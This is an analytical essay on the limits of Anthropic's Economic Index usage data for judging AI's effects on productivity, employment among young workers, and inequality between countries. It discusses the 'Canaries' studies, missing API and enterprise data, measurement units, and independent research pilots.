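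Whether people delegate a task to AI or work on it with AI could affect productivity indirectly, if delegated tasks were faster or failed more often. The time estimates and success rates would already include that effect, so adding the automation share would count it twice. An automation share of 55% rather than 45% therefore doesn't by itself mean that a country has a higher or lower productivity gain.

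Automation may matter more for how the gains are divided. Korinek and colleagues model the US economy up to 2030, and one of their assumptions is the share of AI use that automates work. In their model, automation moves work from labor to capital and forces some workers to change occupation. Across three scenarios, GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than without AI. Workers' share of national income falls from about 60% now to 59.4%, 56.1% or 45.2% in the same scenarios, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a presentation of the model for general readers. Several assumptions change at once between scenarios, so these figures don't isolate the effect of automation.

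### Automation and young workers' jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used Anthropic's split between automation and augmentation to study employment in monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable.

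To get this figure, they sorted occupations into five groups using the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues, then compared the groups within each firm. Their regression, run separately for each age group, has the form:

log(expected employment) = firm-and-group effect + firm-and-month effect + gap for each group and month

The firm-and-month effect removes changes that affect all of a firm's workers of a given age. Suppose a firm employs 100 young people in highly exposed jobs and 100 in the least exposed ones. If the numbers fall to 76 and 90, the effect removes the 10% cut common to both groups, and the relative decline in highly exposed jobs is about 16%.

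The authors then regrouped occupations using Anthropic's data. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where Claude use was mostly automation, but not where it was mostly augmentation. In slides from January 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues give software, accounting and information clerks as examples of the automation group, and management, nursing, and maintenance and repair as examples of the augmentation group.

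The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* updates these results with newer data. Employment still grows less, or falls, in occupations with higher automation shares, but it has no clear relationship with augmentation shares. This is odd because the two shares add up to nearly 100% on Claude.ai as a whole, so a pattern in one should appear in reverse in the other. The mismatch may arise because conversations without a published mode make up a larger part of some occupations' use. Repeating the comparison with only classified conversations would help check this.

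The split between automation and augmentation also partly reflects the type of work. Coding involves many feedback loops, which count as automation, so software jobs would score high on automation even if AI replaced none of their work. The link between automation and employment could then come from a weak market for programmers. In the study, the overall gap between exposed and less exposed jobs persists when computer occupations are excluded, but the same test for the automation split would be more informative.

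### Later versions and replies

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have revised their figures and their interpretation. They first estimated a decline of 13%, using data up to July 2025. In February 2026, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reported that, after controlling for changes within firms, the decline became significant only in 2024. They concluded that other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier fall, which began soon after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

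The August 2026 revision puts the gap at 19%. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that young workers' employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, a gap of 19%. By this measure, the gap in July 2025 was 15% rather than 13%, so the 19% figure doesn't continue the earlier series of 13% and 16%.

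The same revision found no widespread job losses across the economy. The gap came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than from more young people losing their jobs. It shrank when the authors accounted for education, and the estimates that control for changes within firms had become more sensitive to the exact method. The authors call the results descriptive and say they can't tell how much of the gap AI caused.

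Higher interest rates are unlikely to be the main cause of the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the jobs most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates, and that the gap has kept growing since rates peaked. However, their data on sensitivity don't distinguish young workers from older ones.

A harder objection to answer is that similar declines followed earlier recessions. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) used public data to compare young and older workers in exposed and other industries, and found a relative decline of about 16% by the end of 2025. The same comparison gives about 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008–09 recession, both long before generative AI.

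In the earlier episodes, employment in exposed industries fell among older workers too, whereas in the recent one it seems to have risen slightly. Even so, a similar gap can clearly open without AI. Meng and Chen also compared occupations where AI use is automating with those where it is augmenting. The difference was in the same direction as in the payroll data, but it was imprecise and sensitive to trends that began before generative AI.

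Other studies have found mixed effects on employment. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) finds that employment of US workers under 30 in exposed occupations fell by about 8%, mostly because employers hired fewer young people who weren't already working. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear link between AI and total employment. According to Meng and Chen, a Danish study with data on which workplaces had adopted AI also found no decline in early-career employment specific to those workplaces. Low use is unlikely to explain the Danish results, since Denmark's Claude use per person was about twice the average in November 2025.

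Even a proven effect on employment wouldn't reveal the effect on productivity, because employment can fall or rise when productivity rises. If AI makes programmers faster, firms may need fewer of them, or software may become so cheap that customers order far more and firms hire more programmers.

### What an estimate for each country would need

The US method could work elsewhere with two changes. The wages, time fractions and speedups would have to be local, and the calculation would need the share of each task that people actually do with AI, because assuming universal use would erase one of the main differences between countries:

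gain ≈ sum over all tasks of (task's share of local wages × share of the task done with AI × ln(local speedup))

The next table applies this to one task in two invented countries.

| Country | Share of wages | Done with AI | Speedup | Gain in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer | 2% | 30% | 6 | 1.1% |
| Poorer | 0.5% | 10% | 3 | 0.05% |

The gain is about 20 times as large in the richer country. If researchers used the richer country's wages and speedup for both countries and let only the amount of use differ, they would estimate the poorer country's gain at 0.36%, more than six times the correct figure.

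National surveys can show total wages in each occupation, but they work less well where many people farm their own land or run small family businesses. These people have no wage, so researchers have to decide how much of their income counts as pay for work. That choice affects the weight of every other task.

O\*NET's task lists and Claude's estimates of the time spent on each task both describe American jobs. Small differences in time use can matter a lot. Only two of the nine tasks of data entry workers appeared in Anthropic's data, but Claude could do a large part of the job because one of them, entering data from source documents, takes up most of their time. In a country where the same workers spend half the day filing paper, the productivity gain would be much smaller. Surveys that ask workers how they divide their time would be better evidence than another estimate by Claude.

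AI might save more time in countries where workers have little other software, and less where connections are slow and the model handles the local language badly. Anthropic has country averages for the time people spend with and without AI, but the formula needs separate figures for each task, and the privacy filter removes many of these. Timed trials of the same few tasks in several countries would provide such figures and include the time spent checking and rewriting, which logs miss.

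The AUI is a poor substitute for the share of work done with AI. If everything else were equal, the estimated US productivity gain would be about 13 times India's with the AUI, but less than twice India's with Microsoft's AI User Share. Neither measure separates work from other use. A survey that asked workers which tasks they do with AI, and how often, would come closest to measuring the share the formula uses.

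The value of the time saved also affects how quickly use spreads. Anthropic estimates that the work in an average conversation would cost about $55 at US wages. If wages were a thirtieth as high, the same work would cost less than $2, but a subscription priced in dollars would cost the same. Firms in poorer countries might reasonably leave some tasks to people even if AI did them just as fast there as it does in richer ones.

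To compare employment effects across countries, researchers would have to follow young workers' jobs by occupation in each country and measure automation with that country's own conversations. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), which calls the evidence on young workers contested, cites research by Ando and colleagues with data from 110 economies, so comparisons on this scale are possible. But the US result compares occupations within one country, so it gives no basis for predicting that India will lose more entry-level jobs than the United States because India's automation share is ten points higher.

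## What do usage logs leave out about economic effects?

Usage logs don't record what people did with the answers or what happened to their jobs and pay, and that information could reverse any conclusion about economic effects. Data from products the logs don't cover could also reverse the finding about delegation. The unit counted and the American task list matter less, and would probably change the size of the differences between countries rather than their direction.

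### Did AI replace a worker or help one?

The collaboration modes classify how people use Claude in a conversation, but they don't measure effects on hiring or pay. Suppose a physical therapist in private practice spends the last hour of each day writing up notes on eight patients. She starts pasting her shorthand into Claude and asking for finished notes. These conversations are directive, so they count as automation. She uses the time saved to see a ninth patient, and because patients pay by the visit, her income rises by about an eighth. No one loses work, because she had always written the notes herself.

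Suppose a marketing agency employs a senior copywriter and two juniors. The senior copywriter revises each brochure with Claude, asking for one change after another, and finishes twice as many as before. When a junior leaves, the agency doesn't hire a replacement. All the conversations are task iteration, which counts as augmentation, and the logs contain no record of the unfilled job.

The automation share in usage logs doesn't show whether workers' pay and employment will rise or fall. Anthropic cites Gans and Goldfarb (2026), who argue that automating part of a job can raise a worker's income because the remaining tasks become more valuable, at least until AI can do the whole job. Pay and employment can also move in opposite directions. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic removed the tasks that Claude already handles from each occupation. This left travel agents with ticketing but no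 itinerary planning, and property managers with negotiation but no bookkeeping. Under a framework by Autor and Thompson (2025), travel agents' wages might then fall while their employment grows, and property managers' wages might rise while their employment shrinks.

In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, which draws on interviews with Claude users in 159 countries, an American technical support specialist reports losing a job because the company wanted to use an AI system instead. If that system ran on Claude, its work would appear in the API records, but nothing there would connect it to the layoff. In Anthropic's June 2026 survey, 27% of respondents said AI saved them money on services they would otherwise have had to buy. Those savings are lost sales for the providers of those services, whether the AI use is classified as automation or augmentation.

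The same survey gives a reason not to treat automation as a sign of displacement. Respondents who delegated a larger share of their sessions were more optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job. Controlling for how long they had used Claude made little difference. But these are expectations for the next year, and people who are enthusiastic about AI may delegate more. The sample would also exclude anyone who lost a job and then stopped using Claude.

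The labels may still be somewhat informative on average, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues' results on young workers suggest. But those results compare occupations in one country and can't show how a directive conversation affects the person having it.

Anthropic also has Claude estimate whether the user could have done the task alone. In November 2025, it estimated that users could have done so for 82% of software development requests and 96% of requests about everyday life. These estimates don't show what users would have done without AI. If a shopkeeper couldn't have prepared a tax return alone, Claude may have replaced an accountant, or it may have produced a return that the shopkeeper would otherwise have filed late or not at all. Asking a sample of users what they would have done would help distinguish these cases.

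The best way to measure these effects is to follow workers instead of conversations. A company with offices in several countries could give Claude to randomly chosen teams first and compare their output, hiring and pay with those of the teams still waiting. This comparison would miss people who lose work at other firms, so researchers would also need payroll or tax records for whole industries. In the United States, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) project has begun to track economic effects independently of the AI companies. Few low-income countries have payroll data detailed enough for a similar project.

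### Does greater use in rich countries mean greater inequality?

The lack of data on outcomes led to a public dispute in January 2026. The Financial Times covered the new edition of the Index in *Rich countries’ greater use of AI risks deepening inequality, Anthropic warns*, by Hammond, Criddle and Murray. According to The Hans India's *Anthropic Warns AI Boom Could Deepen Global Inequality as It Enters India*, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, told the Financial Times that "you could see a divergence in living standards" if the places that adopt AI early become more productive.

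Strauss replied in *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* that the research didn't support the headline. Anthropic's report estimates a productivity gain only for the United States, so it can't show whether rich countries gain more than poor ones. It also doesn't estimate effects on wages or investment, or model how benefits might spread between countries. Strauss called the claim of future divergence "a hypothesis in search of evidence", but described McCrory's remark as reasonable. The article may also have drawn on a chart showing more use for homework in poorer countries and more personal use in richer ones, but Strauss saw no connection between that pattern and inequality.

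Anthropic's reports mostly discuss economic effects in conditional terms. Appel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that the benefits may concentrate in rich regions "if the productivity gains are larger for high-adoption economies". Axios' *Anthropic data shows uneven AI adoption* (2025) reported that researchers cautioned it was too early to predict how the pattern of delegation would affect jobs. The January edition says only that the patterns raise questions about whether AI will narrow or widen the gaps between countries. Its closing remarks are less careful, stating that expanding access "alone will not suffice" and that developing people's skills is essential, although the data don't measure what either policy would achieve.

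The Financial Times was not wrong to report the warning, because a headline about a risk doesn't need a growth estimate. Strauss is right that the data don't show how likely the outcome is. They also don't show its direction, which depends on how much a conversation is worth in each country.

Claude use per working-age adult is 13 times higher in the United States than in India, and GDP per working-age adult is 33 times higher. If the average Indian adult had 10 conversations a year and GDP per adult in India were $4,000, the American figures would be 130 conversations and $132,000.

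| Value of one conversation | Gain in India | Gain in the United States | Relative income gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 in both countries | 0.25% | 0.10% | Narrows |
| $1 in India, $33 in the United States | 0.25% | 3.25% | Widens |

If a conversation adds the same amount to output everywhere, India gains more relative to its income than the United States does, because use rises less steeply than income. If the value of a conversation rises in line with income, the United States gains 13 times as much. The second assumption is probably closer to the truth, since American programmers earn far more per hour. But a conversation that gives someone their first access to legal advice might be worth more where lawyers are scarce. The gains could also spread through trade, for example if American firms use AI to make cheaper software that Indian firms buy.

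The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* also warns that uneven adoption and unequal readiness could increase inequality between countries. Timed trials of the same tasks in rich and poor countries would help show whether they do.

### Which products are missing from the country data?

Claude is not the main AI product in most countries, so a low AUI may mean that people rarely use AI, or that they use ChatGPT or a local product instead. Suppose 30% of adults use AI in each of two countries, but 10% of those users choose Claude in the first country and 2% in the second. If Claude users are equally active in both countries, the first country's AUI will be five times as high.

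Data on ChatGPT alone have the same weakness. Visits to ChatGPT per internet user were 50 times as high in high-income as in low-income countries in May 2025, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* data page, which attributes part of the gap to people using different platforms in different countries. UNDP estimates that nearly 70% of the world's 1.2 billion AI users live in developing countries. That is less than those countries' share of the world's population, which is consistent with lower use per person, but it would still mean that most AI users live in places where Claude use is low.

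People's choice of AI product can distort the delegation finding as well as the AUI. If most people in a country use ChatGPT and only programmers use Claude, the country's automation share reflects only how its programmers use AI. Adjusting for task mix helps if those programmers do different tasks from other people, but not if they do the same tasks differently.

Use by firms is an even larger omission, because Anthropic's country figures exclude both employers' accounts and the API. The June 2026 edition added monthly API results, but Anthropic still did not break them down by country.

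Even the worldwide API figures leave out firms that reach Claude through cloud providers such as Amazon or Google, because they cover only the first-party API, which the June edition defines as traffic "routed directly through Anthropic". Large companies often prefer to buy software through a cloud provider they already have a contract with, so the missing customers may differ from those in the data.

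Counting firms' API use as well as chat could reverse the difference in automation between low-use and high-use countries. The next table gives a hypothetical example in which chat is ten percentage points more automated in the low-use country, 75% of API work is automation in both countries, and firms in the high-use country use the API much more.

| Country | Chat conversations (automated) | API jobs (automated) | Automation share overall |
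|---|---|---|---|
| High-use | 100 (45) | 100 (75) | 60% |
| Low-use | 100 (55) | 20 (15) | 58% |

The high-use country now has the higher automation share. These amounts of API use are invented, but firms in rich countries plausibly do use the API more. Anthropic's finding is therefore about how people chat with AI and shouldn't be extended to how whole economies use it.

API records would be hard to publish by country because requests come from a customer's server, which may not be in the same country as the users. For example, a request from an internet address in Virginia may come from a company whose users are bookkeepers in Manila. The customer's billing address would show which country's firms pay for Claude, but not where the work takes place. Anthropic could publish API usage by billing country now and ask large customers for a rough breakdown of their users by location.

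Official surveys of firms are a better way to measure AI use as a whole. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 3.7% in fall 2023 to 9.7% in early August 2025, and was about one in four in the information sector. The question covers AI from every provider, and other countries' statistical offices could ask it in the same words. Also asking firms which AI products they use, and for which tasks, would show how typical Claude's customers are.

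### How much work is in a conversation?

A conversation can replace two minutes or two weeks of work, but each counts once toward a country's AUI and automation share. In the June 2026 data, work conversations that produced an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, and those that produced an explanation used about a fifth as many. The typical app conversation thus used at least 15 times as many tokens as the typical explanation conversation.

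Conversations are also a poor measure of how people divide their working time. Data analysis made up 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions and 48.1% of their Claude Code sessions, but an estimated 27.6% of their working time, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. Researchers use Claude for tasks it suits, so a task's share of sessions can be well above or below its share of their working time.

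Counting hours of work instead of conversations would probably narrow the gap in use between countries. Anthropic estimates that the average Claude.ai conversation in November 2025 covered work that would take a person 3.1 hours without AI, and that people in low-use countries tended to bring longer tasks. If the average was 3.6 hours in India and 3.0 in the United States, Americans would have 13 times as many conversations per working-age adult as Indians, but those conversations would cover only about 11 times as many hours of work. The income elasticity of use would also fall slightly.

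Weighting conversations by hours of work could raise or lower a country's automation share. Suppose a country has 50 directive conversations that each cover half an hour of work and 50 iterative ones that each cover three hours. Half of its conversations are automation, but they contain only 14% of the work. Anthropic could publish automation shares weighted by estimated hours alongside the existing ones, since it already has Claude estimate how long each conversation's work would take. The estimates are rough, but errors in individual conversations would partly cancel out in a country with thousands of them.

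Tokens are an objective alternative because software counts them exactly, but they measure how much computing a conversation used, not how valuable it was. Anthropic found that conversations matched to better-paid occupations generally used more tokens, with large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about their tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks. A pharmacist's short question about two drugs that shouldn't be combined may be worth more than a long spreadsheet.

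### Small farms and market stalls in an American task list

O\*NET describes work in the United States, which is mostly done in firms and for wages. In many low-income countries, a large share of workers farm small plots or trade informally, and O\*NET's task list fits their work poorly.

Suppose a farmer in Malawi with one hectare of maize asks Claude how to stop caterpillars without buying pesticide. The American occupational system puts farmers in the Management group with other agricultural managers, and describes their tasks as those of a business with staff, machinery and sales. Claude might match the question to one of those tasks, or to the work of a plant scientist or an agricultural adviser, and the question would then count as management, science or education. None of these labels would show that the household eats most of what it grows, so a better harvest may never appear as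 a wage or a sale.

A similar problem arises with a market trader in Lagos, who may use one conversation to work out who owes money, set tomorrow's prices and write to a supplier. O\*NET spreads these tasks over several office jobs, and Claude has to assign the conversation to one task, perhaps bookkeeping. The trader's expected automation share then depends on how people elsewhere, many of them office workers with spreadsheets, delegate bookkeeping.

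Such errors have a limited effect on the delegation finding. If Claude mislabeled 10% of a country's conversations, and the tasks it chose had a global automation rate 30 points too high, the country's expected automation share would be three points too high, which would hide part of a real excess in automation. If the rate were 30 points too low, the error would create a false excess of three points. Either error is well below the roughly ten-point difference between India and the United States, and farmers and traders probably account for much less than 10% of Claude use in most countries.

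More seriously, the logs leave out people who don't use Claude, so they can't show how AI affects a country as a whole. If AI helps office workers in the capital and does nothing for farmers, the country's task mix can look modern even though most of its workers are unaffected.

Anthropic's request clusters partly solve this problem because they don't depend on the American list. They have revealed local patterns, such as the large share of legal requests in Brazil. But each cluster needs at least 500 conversations, which is a lot for a low-use country. Nigeria's AUI implies roughly 7,000 conversations in a sample of a million. If 3% of them concerned small farms, there would be about 200, too few to form a cluster unless people in other countries asked for the same help. Sampling more heavily in low-use countries would solve this. Anthropic could also match conversations to the International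 Labour Organization's list of occupations, which has separate categories for subsistence farmers and street vendors, and check whether the country results change.

### What can outside researchers check?

AI companies decide which figures about their own products to publish, and "there is no independent source to corroborate" them, as the AI researcher Anka Reuel says in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* (2026). A company could publish accurate figures and still mislead readers by leaving out a product or a measure. Strauss could rerun the income regression only because Anthropic had published the country tables, and nobody outside the company can rerun the step that turns conversations into those tables.

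In August 2026, Anthropic described a pilot that partly changes this. Three groups designed their own studies: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied Claude.ai, and METR studied Claude Code. Anthropic ran the questions through its privacy tool, Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), and gave the groups only the totals, which it has also published.

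The Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. Yet more than half of conversations involved delegating consequential work, which affects others or is hard to undo. People can evidently hand over important tasks and still supervise them, which a simple split between automation and augmentation doesn't capture. The finding about adapted output is less certain, because Claude had to judge it from the conversation, and much of the copying and editing happens afterwards.

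METR is estimating how much time coding agents save. Its early results suggest that newer models save more time, and that Claude's estimates of how long tasks take correlate with how long developers actually spend on them. This correlation supports the time estimates in Anthropic's productivity work, although it again comes from software development.

The agreements gave the researchers real independence to publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic. The company could review their work only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) also describes limits on this independence. The company chose groups it already had relationships with, and its staff had the final say on what data to share. Staff removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the open-ended clusters in each study,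 mostly to avoid revealing how people get around safeguards, according to Anthropic. This is too little to change most results, but outsiders have to rely on the company's account of what those clusters contained.

The pilot excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, whose data matters most for comparing economies. Going by Anthropic's descriptions, none of the three studies compares countries or follows what happened to workers.

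It also meant that only Claude read the conversations. The researchers could test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and compare Claude's answers with the text. Some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on real Claude traffic, which contains less casual and creative use. Anthropic dropped one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading results. The appendix warns that when a question requires a judgment about every conversation, Claude will give one even with little evidence. The question about collaboration modes allows "None", but Claude rarely gives that answer, so the warning may apply there too.

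Privacy limits how far this work can go. Anthropic hired a group at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the pilot's results. The group failed to do so in two weeks, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster. Doing the same for the Economic Index would remove even more tasks from the country tables, especially for countries with few users.

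A better check on the country comparison would have an independent team design the study and read the transcripts. Anthropic could ask users in a dozen countries for permission to share their conversations with the team, and pay those who agree. Native speakers would label the conversations without seeing Claude's labels, and the team would publish Claude's error rate for each country. Volunteers would differ from other users, but the study would still show whether Claude mislabels conversations from some countries more often than others.
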